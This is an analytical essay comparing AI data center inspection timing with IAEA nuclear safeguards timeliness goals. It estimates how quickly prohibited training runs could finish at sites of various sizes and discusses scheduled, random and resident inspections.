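# How Often to Inspect AI Data Centers: Scheduled Visits, Random Visits and Resident Inspectors

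## What inspections of AI data centers are for and how they can be timed

An inspection of an AI data center is a visit in which outsiders check whether the computers inside are doing only what an agreement allows. Researchers have proposed such visits as part of international agreements that would ban or limit the training of very large AI models. Once a state has reported a data center to the inspecting body and opened it to inspection, the inspectors have to decide when to be there. They can come on dates known in advance, come on randomly chosen dates, or live on site. Their choice affects how long a forbidden computation could run before anyone had a chance to notice it.

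No treaty that provides for such inspections is in force. In July 2026, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which call for inspectors on site. Diplomacy has so far produced agreements on other matters. That same month, China Daily reported the signing of an agreement on a global AI organization (*Agreement on global AI organization signed*, 2026). In September, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, their presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Also in November, *US-China Verification of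 Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explored whether the two countries could verify each other's AI commitments at all. Guidance on how to time inspections therefore has to come from other fields, mostly from nuclear inspection.

### Training runs and how to measure them

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts those numbers until the outputs are useful. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes a model, and a prohibited run is one that breaks a limit in the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, defines training broadly to include pre-training, in which a model first learns general patterns from a large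 dataset, and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A narrower definition would let a developer make an existing model much stronger without the work counting as training.

The size of a run is usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. The Nvidia H100, a chip that serves as a common unit of AI computing capacity (the "H100-equivalent"), performs about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format. The draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A single H100 working at full speed would need about 32 years to reach that limit, so developers divide the work among thousands of chips.

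Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The amount of computation used in training is a reasonable proxy, and Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points to evidence that it tracks what models can do. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year, so a fixed limit would permit increasingly capable models unless research into better methods also slowed.

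Computation is also easier to track than the other ingredients of AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares it with data, algorithms, skilled staff, electricity and water. Datasets and algorithms take up almost no physical space, and electricity and water have many other uses. High-end AI chips are specialized, and large-scale AI needs enough of them to fill buildings.

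A limit on total FLOP is hard for inspectors to check. They can establish a site's speed in one visit by counting the chips and checking the model numbers, but the total depends on what those chips did over the previous weeks or months, which inspectors can't learn from a count.

### What the chips in a data center can do

An AI data center holds racks of servers with specialized AI chips, the networking equipment that connects them, power supplies and cooling equipment. The network is important because a large training run uses hundreds or thousands of chips to train one model for weeks or months, and the chips must constantly exchange results to keep their copies of the model synchronized.

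A declared data center is one that a state has reported to the inspecting body and opened to inspection. Baker and colleagues divide verification into three tasks: checking that the reported uses of large-scale computing are what the operator claims, that known data centers have no unreported uses, and that nobody is running a hidden data center. Visits to declared sites can help with the first two tasks. Finding hidden sites takes satellites, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, because no schedule of visits to declared sites would reveal them.

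Most proposals would let declared data centers keep operating. Scher and colleagues, for example, would allow them to continue serving existing models but prohibit large new training runs. Serving a model, which engineers call inference, means running the finished model to produce outputs such as a chatbot's answers, and it doesn't change the model's weights. But the same chips can do both inference and training, so a site that legally serves customers all day may already have everything it needs for a prohibited run.

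An observer might be able to tell training from inference while the chips are running. With the methods of 2025, training needs far more traffic between chips than inference does. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips, so that a group could still answer questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. They are less hopeful about using power consumption to tell the two apart when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the observer. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction harder still, because the chips alternate between generating answers and updating the weights.

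Knowing that a site is training a model is not enough to tell whether it is breaking an agreement. An agreement with a FLOP limit permits smaller runs, so an inspector who finds a run under way also needs to know how much computation has already gone into it. Compliance is even harder to check when a rule depends on what a model is for, because, as Shavit observes, training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

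### Ways of timing a visit

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep their declared nuclear material in peaceful use, has the most carefully defined terms for the timing of inspections. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines a routine inspection by its purpose, which is to compare a state's reports with the operator's records, verify the location, identity, quantity and composition of the nuclear material, and look into possible causes of discrepancies. The definition does not depend on timing, so random, short-notice and unannounced inspections all count as routine.

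| Pattern | Definition | What the operator knows beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | A visit on a date the operator knows well in advance (an ordinary term, with no entry of its own among the Glossary's types of inspection) | The date |
| Random | A routine inspection on a date chosen randomly | Nothing about the date until notice arrives |
| Short-notice | A routine inspection with less advance notice than the normal minimum | The date, but later than usual |
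| Unannounced | A routine inspection with no advance notice before the inspectors arrive | At most, whatever pattern the visits follow |
| Continuous | Activities that maintain unbroken knowledge of the material by witnessing key operations, recording data and verifying information | That observation does not stop |

The standard safeguards agreement normally requires at least 24 hours' notice before inspections of facilities with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5%, and at least one week's notice for all others.

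Inspectors decide separately how to pick the date of a visit and how much warning to give, and a poor choice on one can easily undo a good choice on the other. Operators can predict an unannounced visit if it always falls on the first Monday of the month. If inspectors pick the date at random but give a week's notice, the operator still has a week to prepare. The IAEA combines random dates with little warning in its short notice random inspections.

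Advance notice of an inspection could be especially useful to a data center operator who is cheating. Developers routinely save copies of a partly trained model, called checkpoints, and can resume training from the latest one. An operator who learned of a visit a few days ahead could save the model, stop the run, use the chips for customers' work and resume training after the inspectors left. The interruption might do no more than delay the training.

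The IAEA says that the activities involved in continuous inspection "may or may not require the continuous presence" of inspectors in the facility. By contrast, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe continuous monitoring of data centers as an arrangement in which inspectors are present at all times. It is clearer to distinguish continuous monitoring, which is unbroken observation by people, instruments or both, from resident inspectors, who are stationed permanently at a site, as American inspectors were at the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk. Well-placed sensors with no inspectors on site could easily provide more information about a data center's computations than resident inspectors who are only allowed to watch its gate.

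All of these patterns concern inspections that happen whether or not anyone suspects anything. A challenge inspection is a visit demanded because of a specific suspicion. Wasil and colleagues base their model on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose rules let a state call for an inspection at short notice when it suspects a violation. The IAEA's closest equivalent is the special inspection, which goes beyond the routine effort or the usual places and information. The agency may seek one when the information a state has provided is inadequate. Suspicion largely determines when a challenge inspection happens, whereas the timing of routine inspections has to be planned in advance.

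### Counting material and checking past use

Nuclear inspectors work largely as auditors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors regularly verify those accounts with measurements and surveillance. If plutonium has left a store, a late inspection can still find it missing, but the delay gives the state more time to make a weapon, so the IAEA sets goals for timely detection. Timing can also affect the count itself, because an operator might borrow material from another plant while the inspectors are present. The IAEA sometimes inspects several plants at once to prevent this. Even if the borrowing works, the operator has to keep hiding the shortage.

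A finished training run leaves no such gap in the inventory. An inspector would find every chip still in its rack, with the same serial number, and the chips may be serving customers again within the hour. The run produces a file of weights, which Shavit points out people can copy undetectably. A late inspection may therefore miss the violation, and even one that finds it may come after the weights have left the site.

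*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) also contrasts AI data centers with uranium plants. Inspectors can tell civilian fuel from weapons material by measuring how far a plant has enriched its uranium. At a data center, the paper argues, they would find no physical traces that separate permitted from prohibited computations. This is right about the hardware but somewhat too strong as a general claim, because a large run draws power, sends traffic across the network and normally leaves entries in computer logs. However, power use and traffic leave no trace unless someone records them at the time, and by default the operator keeps the records.

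Some of the checks that Wasil and colleagues propose depend only on the state of the site on the day of the inspection. Inspectors could match chip identifiers to the declared inventory, confirm that total computing speed is within the limit, and look for tampering. To learn about past use, they would need activity logs from the chips and records of training runs. Wasil and colleagues think that data center inspections will probably require chips that keep such logs to detect unauthorized training, and they list doctored logs among the ways to evade inspection.

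Shavit proposes creating the missing trace deliberately. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a record of every training run. Inspectors would later sample chips and check that the snapshots matched the declared runs. If this worked, a visit could uncover a prohibited run from the past few months. But many chips already sold lack the security features it would need.

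Another approach is closer to nuclear bookkeeping. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center's operator keeps a register of what the chips have done, lets outsiders verify it (for instance by rerunning part of a declared job), and then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. A site with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month. If inspectors can confirm what happened in 7 million of them, the remaining 200,000 could yield about 7 × 10²³ FLOP at full speed, which is under a limit of 10²⁴. But after a second month with the same gap, the total would be about 1.4 × 10²⁴, and an operator could exceed the limit by spreading one run over both months. Inspectors also cannot recount last month's chip-hours, whereas they can weigh a container of plutonium again.

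The IAEA's statistical methods cover both defective items in a store and events such as the misuse of a plant. The chance of selecting a defective item depends on how many items inspectors sample, while the chance of looking at the right moment to detect an event depends on how often inspectors act and how long evidence of it persists. A prohibited training run is an event, and without trustworthy records, evidence of it may last little longer than the run itself.

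This makes the timing of visits more important for data centers than one would expect from how ready inspections are to use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic or surprise visits as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Reliable methods for finding out what a chip did in the past are less mature. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the verification methods they survey to need years of research, and argue that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. If visits alone had to make up for missing records, at least one would have to take place during the run.

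## How nuclear inspectors set a deadline for detection

The IAEA bases how often it inspects a nuclear plant on how long a state would need to turn the plant's material into parts for a bomb. Its standard agreement with states that have no nuclear weapons aims to detect in good time any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons or unknown purposes, and to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection". According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agreement left these terms undefined, and an advisory group of experts spent several years putting numbers on them. The group submitted its estimates in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the IAEA accepted them as guidelines, not requirements.

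### From a quantity of material to a number of visits

The calculation begins with the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which would need more enrichment for use in a weapon. These figures allow for processing losses, so they differ from the smallest masses that can sustain a chain reaction. Cochran, who worked on nuclear policy at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thinks the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. He adds that much lower values could also change estimates of how long a state would need to process the material.

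That processing time, called the conversion time, runs from when a state has the material until it has made the finished metal components. The IAEA's estimates assume that the state has already built the necessary plants, practiced on dummy material, and made and tested the non-nuclear parts of the device. They exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon. Cochran checked the shortest estimate, 7 to 10 days for metal, against the Hiroshima bomb. The United States probably did not have enough enriched uranium for the bomb until about July 14, 1945, and the last components left New Mexico by plane on July 26. Allowing two days to move the metal to Los Alamos, he concludes that the laboratory made the last components in nine days or less.

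The 2001 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines detection time as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery, and says it should roughly match the conversion time. It also lists the classic timeliness goals, the target detection times that determine how often inspectors visit: one month for unirradiated direct-use material, three months for irradiated direct-use material, and one year for indirect-use material.

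Direct-use material is plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, which a weapon maker can use without enriching it further or changing it in a reactor. If it is inside irradiated fuel, the weapon maker first has to separate it chemically from highly radioactive waste. Low-enriched uranium is the main indirect-use material. The IAEA's 2022 edition keeps the significant quantities and conversion times, but its chapter on safeguards concepts no longer lists the three goals.

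| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) | Checks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month | 12 |
| Pure compounds, unirradiated mixtures and scrap | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month | 12 |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months | 4 |
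| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year | 1 |

The last column follows from the timeliness goal. Suppose a fuel plant stores 40 kg of plutonium as oxide powder. That is five significant quantities, enough for the timeliness goal to apply. The powder is unirradiated direct-use material with a conversion time of one to three weeks, and its goal is one month. Checks can be no more than a month apart, so the plant needs twelve a year: one full annual inventory and eleven shorter interim checks. If the same 40 kg were still in spent reactor fuel, four checks a year would be enough.

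This assumes that inspectors know the result of each check immediately. If their analysis took a week, they would have to visit about every three weeks, or 17 times a year, to find every diversion within a month.

The goals also don't specify how thorough a check has to be. In the 2001 edition, the IAEA plans its measurements for a detection probability of either 90% ("high") or 20% ("low"), so a plant could be inspected on schedule every time and still have a good chance of hiding a loss.

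### Sudden and gradual diversion

Interim checks are meant to catch abrupt diversion, when a state removes a significant quantity in a single action. A smaller removal can also count as abrupt if it takes a large share of the declared stock. Inspectors can notice a loss this large by counting containers and checking seals, as long as they arrive before the state has used the material.

A state could instead take about 155 grams of plutonium a week, which adds up to 8 kg over a year. This is called protracted diversion, and counting containers every month would probably miss it. Inspectors look for it by calculating a material balance, usually once a year. They add what came in to the opening stock, then subtract what went out and what remains. The result, called "material unaccounted for", should be zero. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman's *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (2014)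 gives the detection deadlines for plutonium and highly enriched uranium as one month after an abrupt diversion and one year after the start of a gradual one.

Measurement error limits what the annual balance can detect, and more frequent visits wouldn't make the measurements more accurate. Kuperman and colleagues describe a large reprocessing plant that handles 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year and measures its plutonium to within 1%. If inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting a loss and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, the smallest loss they can expect to find is 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. Under those two requirements, the smallest detectable loss is about 3.3 times the standard error of the balance, so the standard error here is about 75 kg, which is 1% of roughly 7.5 tonnes of plutonium.

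More frequent balances can help, because less plutonium passes through the plant in each period. Marvin Miller of MIT showed in 1990 that weekly inventories could reveal an abrupt loss of one significant quantity, according to Kuperman and colleagues. But taking the inventory of a large plant takes about a week, including preparation and cleaning out the equipment, so weekly accounting is practical only if instruments can measure the material while the plant is running.

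Cheating at an enrichment plant can be closer to the data center problem. Miller, whom Cochran quotes, describes plants where inspectors came every month and stayed for several days. After they left, the operator could feed undeclared uranium into the centrifuges and produce extra low-enriched uranium. All the declared material and machines would still be there. Inspectors could swab surfaces for particles of highly enriched uranium, which are hard to contain, but at the time they had no way to detect extra production at the permitted enrichment level. A prohibited training run on declared chips would likewise be undeclared work on permitted equipment.

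### Cochran's objection and the replies

Cochran first objects that the one-month goal is longer than the conversion time it should match, three to four times as long for metal. A state that removed plutonium metal the day after a monthly check could have finished components in ten days, almost three weeks before the inspectors returned. The mismatch is smaller for other materials, because the goals for irradiated fuel and low-enriched uranium equal the top of the conversion range. Cochran would set every goal at the bottom of the range, which would mean about 52 checks a year instead of 12 for plutonium, 12 instead of 4 for irradiated fuel, and 4 instead of 1 for low-enriched uranium.

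Cochran also argues that both the goal and the conversion time are far too short for diplomacy to stop a state from making a weapon. He thinks there would not even be time for IAEA staff to report to the agency's Board of Governors and for the Board to report to the UN Security Council. More visits can't solve this problem, because if a state needs ten days to make the components, detecting the diversion on the first day still leaves other governments only ten days to respond. He would therefore bar states without nuclear weapons from holding a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and from operating enrichment plants or sizeable reprocessing plants.

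The conversion times describe a state that has already prepared everything in secret. Most states arguably have not, but inspectors can rarely be sure of that. The Safeguards Criteria, rules that the IAEA introduced in 1991 to set how often and how intensively it checks, are therefore based on the premise that no one can rule out hidden conversion plants.

A monthly check could be worthwhile even when conversion takes ten days, because it may still deter diversion. The standard agreement refers to a risk of early detection, not a guarantee, and a government that fears exposure may decide against diversion even if inspectors have only a modest chance of catching it in time. According to the IAEA's 2022 Glossary, deterrence is expected to grow with the agency's ability to detect violations, though the level of deterrence is essentially impossible to quantify. But deterrence works here only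 if the state can't predict the check. If visits fall on fixed monthly dates, a state that diverts metal the day after one visit runs almost no risk of the next one catching it in time.

Deterrence also depends on what happens after detection. Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able to Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, argues that a state won't be deterred if it thinks it can ignore, delay or withstand the consequences. A state that expects detection may still go ahead if it also expects to finish before other governments agree on a response, so the reply doesn't fully answer Cochran's point about diplomacy.

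The dispute is older than Cochran's paper. Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, reported wide disagreement about how to define timeliness, how much of it inspectors needed, and whether to put more effort into speed or sensitivity. At the time, many member states gave more weight to assurance that no diversion had occurred than to deterrence. A careful annual account can provide that assurance, but it comes too late to serve as a warning. Larrimore, a retired IAEA official who helped write the Safeguards Criteria, says in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* that the main goal should be to warn the Board early enough for governments to act. Cochran finds the goals inadequate by the same standard.

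Sources also disagree about whether inspectors met their goals. Cochran says that limited resources and resistance from member states kept the number of inspections below what the goals required. Roberts says the agency "rarely met the goals". The best figures are in *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (2017) by Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, who took them from the agency's annual implementation reports. In 2000, the IAEA fully met its timeliness goals at 85% of facilities with direct-use material and partly met them at another 7%. "Partly" could mean that inspectors had made the required checks in just over 70% of the intervals. These figures are hard to reconcile with "rarely", at least for that year. Later performance is harder to judge because the 2010 report no longer separated timeliness from quantity, and the 2015 report had no information on whether inspectors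 met their goals.

### Fitting the deadline to the state

Under the Safeguards Criteria, the number of visits depended largely on the type of facility and the kind and amount of material, regardless of which state owned them. According to Larrimore, this was meant to make inspections more consistent worldwide. States with large nuclear industries felt they received too many visits.

The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program in 1991 exposed a different weakness. Roberts writes that the IAEA appears to have formally met its timeliness goals in Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya while all four pursued illegal nuclear work, and that it detected violations only in North Korea. In Iraq, some of the work took place in buildings that the inspection agreement didn't cover, so monthly visits to declared stores could not have revealed it.

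The IAEA responded by seeking wider access and by looking at each state as a whole. In 1997 its Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places. If a state has this protocol in force and the agency finds no sign of diversion or secret nuclear activity, it can conclude that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The agency calls this the "broader conclusion" and first drew it in 1999. The 2001 Glossary already allowed longer timeliness goals for such states, and the agency could extend the goal for spent fuel at power reactors from three months to a year. Diverted spent fuel is of little use to a weapon maker without a reprocessing plant, so inspectors have more time to detect a diversion if they are confident that the state has no hidden plant.

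Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) divide the history of safeguards into three stages: rules for each facility, the "integrated safeguards" that began around 2000 and combined the old and new powers, and the state-level concept, which the IAEA introduced in 2004. Under the state-level concept, analysts map the ways a particular state could obtain one significant quantity of weapons-usable metal. They then set a performance target for each objective, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period, and decide how often and how intensively to inspect to meet it. They also consider six factors specific to the state, including its nuclear industry, the quality of its own accounting, its cooperation with the agency and whether inspectors can carry out random inspections at short notice.

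To suit this method, the 2022 Glossary defines detection time as an estimate of the time available for detecting a step in an acquisition path, such as the time from diversion until the end of the path. The 2001 definition set a limit on how late detection could be, usually based on the material, while the new one starts from the whole sequence of actions a state would have to take. In the Glossary's example, a state diverts spent fuel, reprocesses it without declaring the work, and converts the plutonium to metal at a secret site. Inspectors may be able to detect any of these steps, and the time available depends on what the state can already do.

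Cochran cites an Oak Ridge study that concluded a simple reprocessing plant could start work four to six months after construction began and produce its first 10 kg of plutonium about a week later. If a state diverted spent fuel before it had such a plant, inspectors would have much longer than the traditional three months to detect the attempt. But a state trying to avoid detection would build the plant first and divert the fuel last, so the longer deadline is justified only if inspectors would probably notice the construction.

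Kuperman and colleagues similarly argue that fewer checks at declared plants are safe only if the IAEA can find every secret plant in the country and the state can't send diverted material abroad for processing. They consider both assumptions questionable. They support less predictable inspections and the search for hidden sites, but not as a substitute for strict checks at declared facilities. Roberts adds that a state might deliberately earn the IAEA's confidence, wait for inspections to become less frequent, and then divert material. He also worries that judging states instead of facilities could make verification more political.

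Supporters reply that equal numbers of visits don't produce equal assurance when states have very different capabilities. *IAEA Safeguards System Implementing the State Level Concept* traces the idea to concern about effectiveness, whereas Kuperman and colleagues describe integrated safeguards as partly a way to save money. The two motives are compatible, and Roberts notes that the amount of material under safeguards grew fivefold between 1987 and 2010 while inspection days stayed roughly constant. Larrimore recalls the guiding principle as "differentiation without discrimination". He considers the old Criteria suitable for states that wanted to keep their commitments but insufficient where facts cast doubt on a state's compliance.

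Both sides have a reasonable case. A uniform deadline wastes visits on states that are not cheating. A tailored deadline avoids that waste, but it risks the more dangerous failure that critics identify, which is that an agency that wrongly trusts a state will make the fewest visits where they are most needed. Negotiators of an AI agreement would also have to choose whether to base the deadline only on a site's hardware or to include what inspectors believe about the state.

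Member states are still discussing the state-level approach. The IAEA's 2025 report to its General Conference notes that the conference had again welcomed the clarifications in a 2014 document, where the agency explained that the approach gave neither side new rights or obligations. In *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, an interview with the former IAEA official Tariq Rauf, Gevorgyan (2026) writes that effectiveness, objectivity and political pressure are increasingly prominent in expert debate.

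The old one-month goal is also still in use, most visibly in Iran. The IAEA stopped its verification there on June 13, 2025, when Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities, and later withdrew its inspectors. At the end of July, it reminded Iran that its goal for detecting the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium was one month, so verification of the declared stock was "already overdue". The Director General's report *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) says that Iran had given no access to the affected facilities by February 27, 2026, more than eight months after inspections stopped. Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 60%. The agency asked to check the material inside. Iran replied that normal inspections were "untenable"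 under the circumstances.

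## How quickly a prohibited training run can finish

For an AI data center, the closest counterpart to the nuclear conversion time is the length of the training run itself. Four quantities determine it:

duration = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved)

Total FLOP is the number of floating-point operations that all the run's chips perform from start to finish. The number of chips includes only those working on the run, which may be a small share of the chips at the site. Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second in a given number format. The last quantity, utilization, is always below 100% because chips spend some time waiting for data or for results from other chips.

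Sixteen H100s would need about a week for a training run of 10²² FLOP, assuming 8-bit training at 50% utilization. Scher and colleagues make this assumption and consider it realistic but optimistic. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and roughly twice as many with 8-bit numbers, so at 50% utilization each H100-equivalent performs about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second. Sixteen would perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ per second and finish the run in 625,000 seconds.

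The table below applies the same speed to larger sites. Its last row is Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis. In late November 2026 it had the most computing capacity of any site tracked by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements.

| H100-equivalents | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
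| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 200 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 3 years | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 116 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days | 116 days |
| 1,475,000 (Colossus 2) | 7 seconds | 11 minutes | 19 hours | 8 days |

The shortest times are theoretical, because a run of 10²² FLOP is too small to divide efficiently among a million chips. An operator is also unlikely to give a whole site to one run. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* notes that data centers can run many jobs at once, and the buildings of a large site may not share a network. But a tenth of Colossus 2 could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two hours and 10²⁶ in eight days. Huawei's smaller data center in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts at 81,000 H100-equivalents, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three and a half hours.

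The assumed speed is somewhat higher than the best published results. NVIDIA reports a record of 1,648 trillion FLOP per second for each GB300, one of its newer chips, while pre-training a 671-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counts 110,000 of these chips as about 278,000 H100-equivalents, so the record is about 650 trillion FLOP per second for each H100-equivalent. At that speed, every run in the table would take about 1.5 times as long.

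Inspectors should probably still plan with the shorter times, because a deadline that is too strict does less harm than one that is too loose. The IAEA's conversion times likewise assume a state that has prepared everything in advance. Better software can also speed up training on the same chips. According to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records as GB200 Efficiency Improves*, the GB300 reached only 1,088 trillion in November 2025 but had reached the record figure by June 2026.

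### How long real runs take

The largest real runs take months. In a comment on *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a member of Epoch AI says large runs commonly take up to 90 days and cites Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. That figure is now out of date. Epoch AI estimates from data on 38 leading language models that training times have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

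Epoch AI expects this growth to stop at about nine months. Chips and training methods improve so fast that a developer planning a longer run would get a better model by starting later. On the current trend, the longest runs will reach that point around May 2027, with a 90% range of August 2025 to September 2029. The central estimate implies that a leading run in late 2026 would last about seven months.

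Reports on the newest models mostly give the number of chips rather than the training time. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes the run as the company's largest so far. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) identifies the chips as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell but does not give the length of the run. By Epoch AI's conversion, 100,000 of these chips equal about 250,000 H100s. At the table's speed, they could supply about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, more than the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest run for which Epoch AI had a total in mid-2026.

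Even so, inspectors may not have months to find a prohibited run. Commercial developers have used faster sites to train bigger models, but someone trying to pass a fixed limit unnoticed would want to use them to finish sooner. All of Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's computation in about four days, or six at NVIDIA's record speed.

Lee (2025) made a similar comparison for Epoch AI in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, using an older model, GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Lee calculated that the largest data center in December 2025 could complete more than 20 runs of that size a month, or one every day and a half. Lee expected a single site to complete over 225 a month by the end of 2027, or about one every three hours.

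### Further training of an existing model

A violator who already has a capable model may not need to train one from scratch, because fine-tuning or reinforcement learning can improve the existing model, often with far less computation than it took to create. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of such a project, in which developers adapted an existing model to Indian languages on Nvidia H200 chips, whose peak speed is about the same as an H100's.

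| Stage | Chip-hours | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training, all phases | about 35,000 | 35 hours |
| Fine-tuning on examples | about 17,200 | 17 hours |
| Reinforcement learning | 763 | 46 minutes |

The totals leave out tests, failed attempts and discarded runs, so the whole project used more. The times in the last column assume that the work divides perfectly among the chips. That assumption is least realistic for reinforcement learning, in which the model must finish writing its answers before the developer can use them to update the weights. The run here went through 40 such rounds, and extra chips can't make a round shorter than the time it takes to write the slowest answer needed for the update.

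Reinforcement learning at the leading companies is much bigger than this and is taking up a growing share of their effort. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* estimates that GPT-5's final training run took less computation than GPT-4.5's because OpenAI focused on the training that follows pre-training. A newer flagship model can therefore come from a smaller final training run, although GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop once experiments are counted.

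Inspectors who base their deadline on the length of a full run could miss this kind of training. An agreement might set a lower limit for it, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does at 10²³ FLOP, but a lower limit takes less time to reach. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would need 28 hours to reach 10²³ FLOP, and one with 100,000 would need 17 minutes.

### Stopping and resuming

The times in the table cover only computing, which doesn't have to be continuous because developers can resume a run from a checkpoint. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes a site of 100,000 chips about 12 days, or 278 hours, so an operator who trained for eight hours each night and served customers by day would finish in 35 nights. If inspectors announced a two-day visit every month and the operator paused training for each one, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on the same chips would take 124 days instead of 116.

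An operator can also use fewer chips for longer, within wide limits. A tenth of a site's chips can do the same work in ten times as long, and an operator might even divide a run among several sites, so it is often more useful to measure a run in chip-hours. At the table's speed, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 278,000 chip-hours. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents can supply that with 12% of its daily capacity, and Colossus 2 with less than 1%.

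Inspectors could easily overlook a share this small. Epoch AI notes that large AI data centers typically draw only 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. An operator could fit a run of 10²⁴ FLOP into hours when inspectors would expect some of the chips to be idle. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP at Colossus 2 would be much harder to hide, since it would need every chip for eight days or a tenth of them for almost three months.

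### Faster sites and shorter deadlines

As data centers grow, a training run can reach any fixed compute limit sooner. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September 2024 the largest was Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would have needed 12 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. By May 2026 it was Meta's Prometheus site, with 760,000 H100-equivalents, which would have needed a day and a half. Colossus 2 would now need 19 hours.

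If doubling continues at this rate, the time a run takes at the largest site would fall to an eighth in 21 months, so a four-week run would take three and a half days. Better training methods also cut the computation needed to reach a given ability roughly threefold each year. Together, the two trends would cut the time to reach that ability at the largest site to about a tenth each year.

An agreement that restricted new chips and new research would slow both trends, which is one reason to include such restrictions. Without them, inspectors would have to recalculate the deadline for each site whenever its equipment changed. Colossus 2 grew from 278,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025 to 1,112,000 in June 2026, which cut the time it would need to perform 10²⁷ FLOP from 42 days to 10. Inspections scheduled for the original equipment would by then have been about a quarter as frequent as needed.

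### Choosing the deadline

Inspectors need to detect a violation before it achieves its purpose. For a training run, that could be when the run ends, when someone first uses the model, or when someone first copies its weights.

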